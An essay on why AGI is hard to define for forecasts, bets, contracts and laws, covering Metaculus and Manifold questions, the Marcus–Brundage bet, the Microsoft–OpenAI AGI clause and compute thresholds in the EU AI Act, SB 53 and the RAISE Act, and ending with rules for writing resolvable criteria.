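Each question on a forecasting website has resolution rules that determine when the event counts as having happened. Barnett (2020) asked *When will the first general AI system be devised* on the forecasting site Metaculus. In October 2025, the combined estimate was October 2033. By November 2026, it was April 15, 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

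These dates are for a system that passes a short list of tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another site, requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which people exchange text, images and audio, and the judges try to expose the machine. The same system must also score highly on exam questions from many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and assemble a model car from instructions.

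A developer could build a system that passed all four tests but couldn't learn an unfamiliar job, remember last week's work or go a day without supervision. The question would then resolve, although many readers would say that AGI had not arrived. The price in Manifold's market on this possibility, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, implied a 76% chance that the winning system wouldn't deserve to be called AGI. That figure comes from seven people betting play money, so it shows that some people have this worry but is weak evidence of how likely the outcome is.

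The rules can also fail by leaving the question open after the event its readers cared about has happened, for example if AI took over most office work but nobody had it build the model car.

Another weakness is that a forecast can depend partly on testers' interest, as an easier question, about "weakly general" AI, may show. Metaculus (2023) requires a system to pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, but that contest last took place in 2019. At some point before September 2025, the estimate in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 11, 2026. By October 2025, it had moved later, to August 2027, though AI had been improving quickly. Forecasters may have begun to doubt that anyone would run the tests.

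A title can mislead readers on its own. Manifold's *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?* resolved to "before 2026" because one AI had done more than half of the tasks on the question writer's list. The title makes clear that the tasks were the writer's own, but a headline based on it might omit this.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, was a much clearer target for forecasts. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude, in November 2026, and a computer checked every step. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that people had named this result in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI, and that a week earlier forecasters still expected it in 2035.

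People can debate who proved the Riemann Hypothesis, even though they don't have to debate whether it is proved. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Gary Marcus argues that Claude couldn't have done it alone, because Alpöge guided the work for months. If a forecasting question had been only about when "AI" would prove the hypothesis, the judges would have had to decide how much human help was too much.

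### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, tried to settle such details beforehand. On December 30, 2024, they chose ten tasks and agreed that AI would have to be able to do eight by the end of 2027 for Brundage to win. They divided the tasks by the human ability each requires:

- **Ordinary adults (four tasks).** Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters, do the same for a new novel, write accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
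- **Experts (two tasks).** Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **The most proficient people (four tasks).** Write a Pulitzer-caliber book, write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, make a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery, and turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The first three allow little or no human involvement.

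Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks because they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in robotics. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task, but can't use ten entirely separate systems. Marcus and Brundage suggested a budget of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide, and can count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it. This allows the bet to be settled without running every test, but the judges may have to guess.

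If Brundage is wrong, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks, and if he is right, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. At those odds, Brundage needs a 10 in 11 chance of winning (about 91%) to break even. But both have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result changes only which charities get the money.

For Brundage to win, an AI must complete eight tasks. Only seven remain without the book, the screenplay and the discovery, so it must complete at least one of those three. The bet could depend on whether the judges think a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar. Failing to write one wouldn't show that an AI lacks general intelligence, since almost everyone would fail too.

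The easier tasks are also open to dispute. An AI may write one flawless legal brief and invent a case in the next, but the task doesn't specify how many briefs the AI has to write. Only the proof task specifies a number. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about that task, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that build on results already in computer-readable libraries, or close to them, and required 20 successes on 20 papers.

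On the day OpenAI released Astra, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. He is one of the two bettors, and the judges may disagree with him. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that it could do the video game task, although commercial games are far more varied than those puzzles. Its formalization of the Navier–Stokes proof is evidence that it could do the proof task, but that is one proof and the task requires 20. AI had come visibly closer on some tasks, but nobody had run the tests that would show whether it could do them.

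Litt had also made a bet against AI's mathematical ability, which grew out of a discussion in March 2025. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had conceded the bet, accepting that AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. The bet was about a much narrower ability than general intelligence.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

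For several years, the rights to some very valuable software could have depended on the meaning of AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement took the term from OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) recounts that under one clause, Microsoft would lose its rights to any later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI. The clause was meant to keep something so important from becoming one company's property.

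But OpenAI would have had a large stake in the board's decision. Siegler says the clause gave OpenAI power over Microsoft, because OpenAI could use it to take back its AI.

In 2023, according to Huxiu, the companies added a second trigger, a system that could generate profits of about $100 billion. Accountants can check a profit figure, but it is a poor measure of general intelligence. If five companies each built an AI that could do any job, competition might keep prices so low that none of them made $100 billion, while a company with a very popular narrow product might make that much. And if the trigger was what a system *could* earn, someone would still have had to forecast its profits.

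On October 28, 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including those made after AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the experts would decide. They would need a standard, and the AGI Society says that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. Huxiu reports that in February 2026 the two companies issued a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged.

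Two months later, they replaced both with dates. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's license would run through 2032 and would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and The Decoder reported that the clause was gone.

Dates make business planning much easier, since both companies can agree on when one has arrived. But the published terms no longer address the original worry, so if OpenAI builds something in 2028 that everyone agrees is AGI, Microsoft's license continues as before.

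Under the 2025 agreement, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel. By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, the change meant that a declaration would have no effect on the contract. Huxiu notes that Altman had said about a week earlier that OpenAI wasn't quite there, but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put progress at 80%. With no money depending on which answer was right, the three executives could disagree. This doesn't show that OpenAI dropped the clause in order to make the announcement, and Huxiu draws no conclusion about motives.

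### What the laws measure instead

Lawmakers have avoided defining AGI. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, defined as those that display "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition contains no comparison with people, so a mediocre chatbot can meet it. To make generality easier to check, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

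The act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company can contest this presumption for its own model, and the Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model that took fewer operations to train but is just as capable.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses generality as a criterion, but applies only to "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties are for developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise combines a threshold for computing power with one of $500 million in revenue.

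Computing power and revenue are practical measures because a company can estimate its computing needs before it starts training, and an auditor can check its revenue without having to judge whether Claude understands anything. But lawmakers are worried about what the models can do, and both are only indirect measures of that.

Computing power measures how much a company put into training a model, but not how well the company used it. An efficient developer could train a highly capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that model would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

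SB 53 might still cover the developer, because a company that trains even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer. But when the company releases a model below the threshold, it would not have to produce the report that the law requires for a new frontier model. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, so it would cover more of these models, and the Commission can deal with the exceptions. California has a slower remedy, a yearly review in which the state's technology department recommends changes to the definitions.

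Fixed thresholds also become less useful as training methods improve. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train could then be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25. The later model would still be just above the European threshold, but at only about a ninth of the Californian one.

Testing capabilities directly, as company safety frameworks do, would serve the purpose of these laws better, though people would have to agree on the tests and keep them up to date. Computing power seems most useful for deciding which models to test, but the models left untested could still be harmful.

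### Rules for a test that people can settle

Someone drafting a forecast, a bet or a contract can avoid most of these disputes with a few precautions:

- **Describe the event that matters to you.** If you are worried about jobs, write about paid work. If you are worried about losing access to a supplier's software, write down which software and for how long.
- **Use a list of tasks that neither side wrote.** A 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) required machines to do more than 90% of the tasks in O*NET, a database of occupations, better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. Fixing the year prevents the human standard from rising as workers begin to use AI themselves.
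- **Replace "reliably" with an error rate.** *AI and Its Consequences* includes a forecast about an AI that enforces the chess rule that a player who touches a piece must move it. The AI has to miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations.
- **Limit the cost, the tools and the human help.** Say whether a person may choose the approach, correct mistakes or pick the best of several attempts.
- **Choose a judge who gains nothing from either answer.** Name a substitute too, and say who will pay for the test and what happens if nobody runs it.
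- **Say how to treat uncertain measurements.** *AI and Its Consequences* also asks whether, by March 2027, agents will be able to do software tasks that take people eight hours, at a 50% success rate, according to METR or another public evaluation. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is above eight hours, but its margin of error extends well below, so the rule should say whether the central estimate is enough.
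- **Try to break the rule before you sign it.** Imagine a system that passes and disappoints everyone, then one that fails and changes the world. If either is easy to imagine, change the wording.

Under these rules, "AGI by 2028" might become "By December 31, 2028, one AI system on public sale completes at least 180 of 200 tasks, drawn at random from the O*NET tasks that a person can do at a computer. It gets one attempt at each, with no human help, and may cost no more than the median worker's pay for the task in 2025. An arbitrator chooses three professionals in each field, who compare the system's work with a median worker's without knowing which is which. A majority must find the system's work at least as good."

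Even this draft would need more work, because a system that can do exactly 90% of all such tasks would pass only about half the time, depending on which 200 are drawn. The two sides could require 190 successes if a false alarm would be expensive, or accept 170 if a missed event would be worse.
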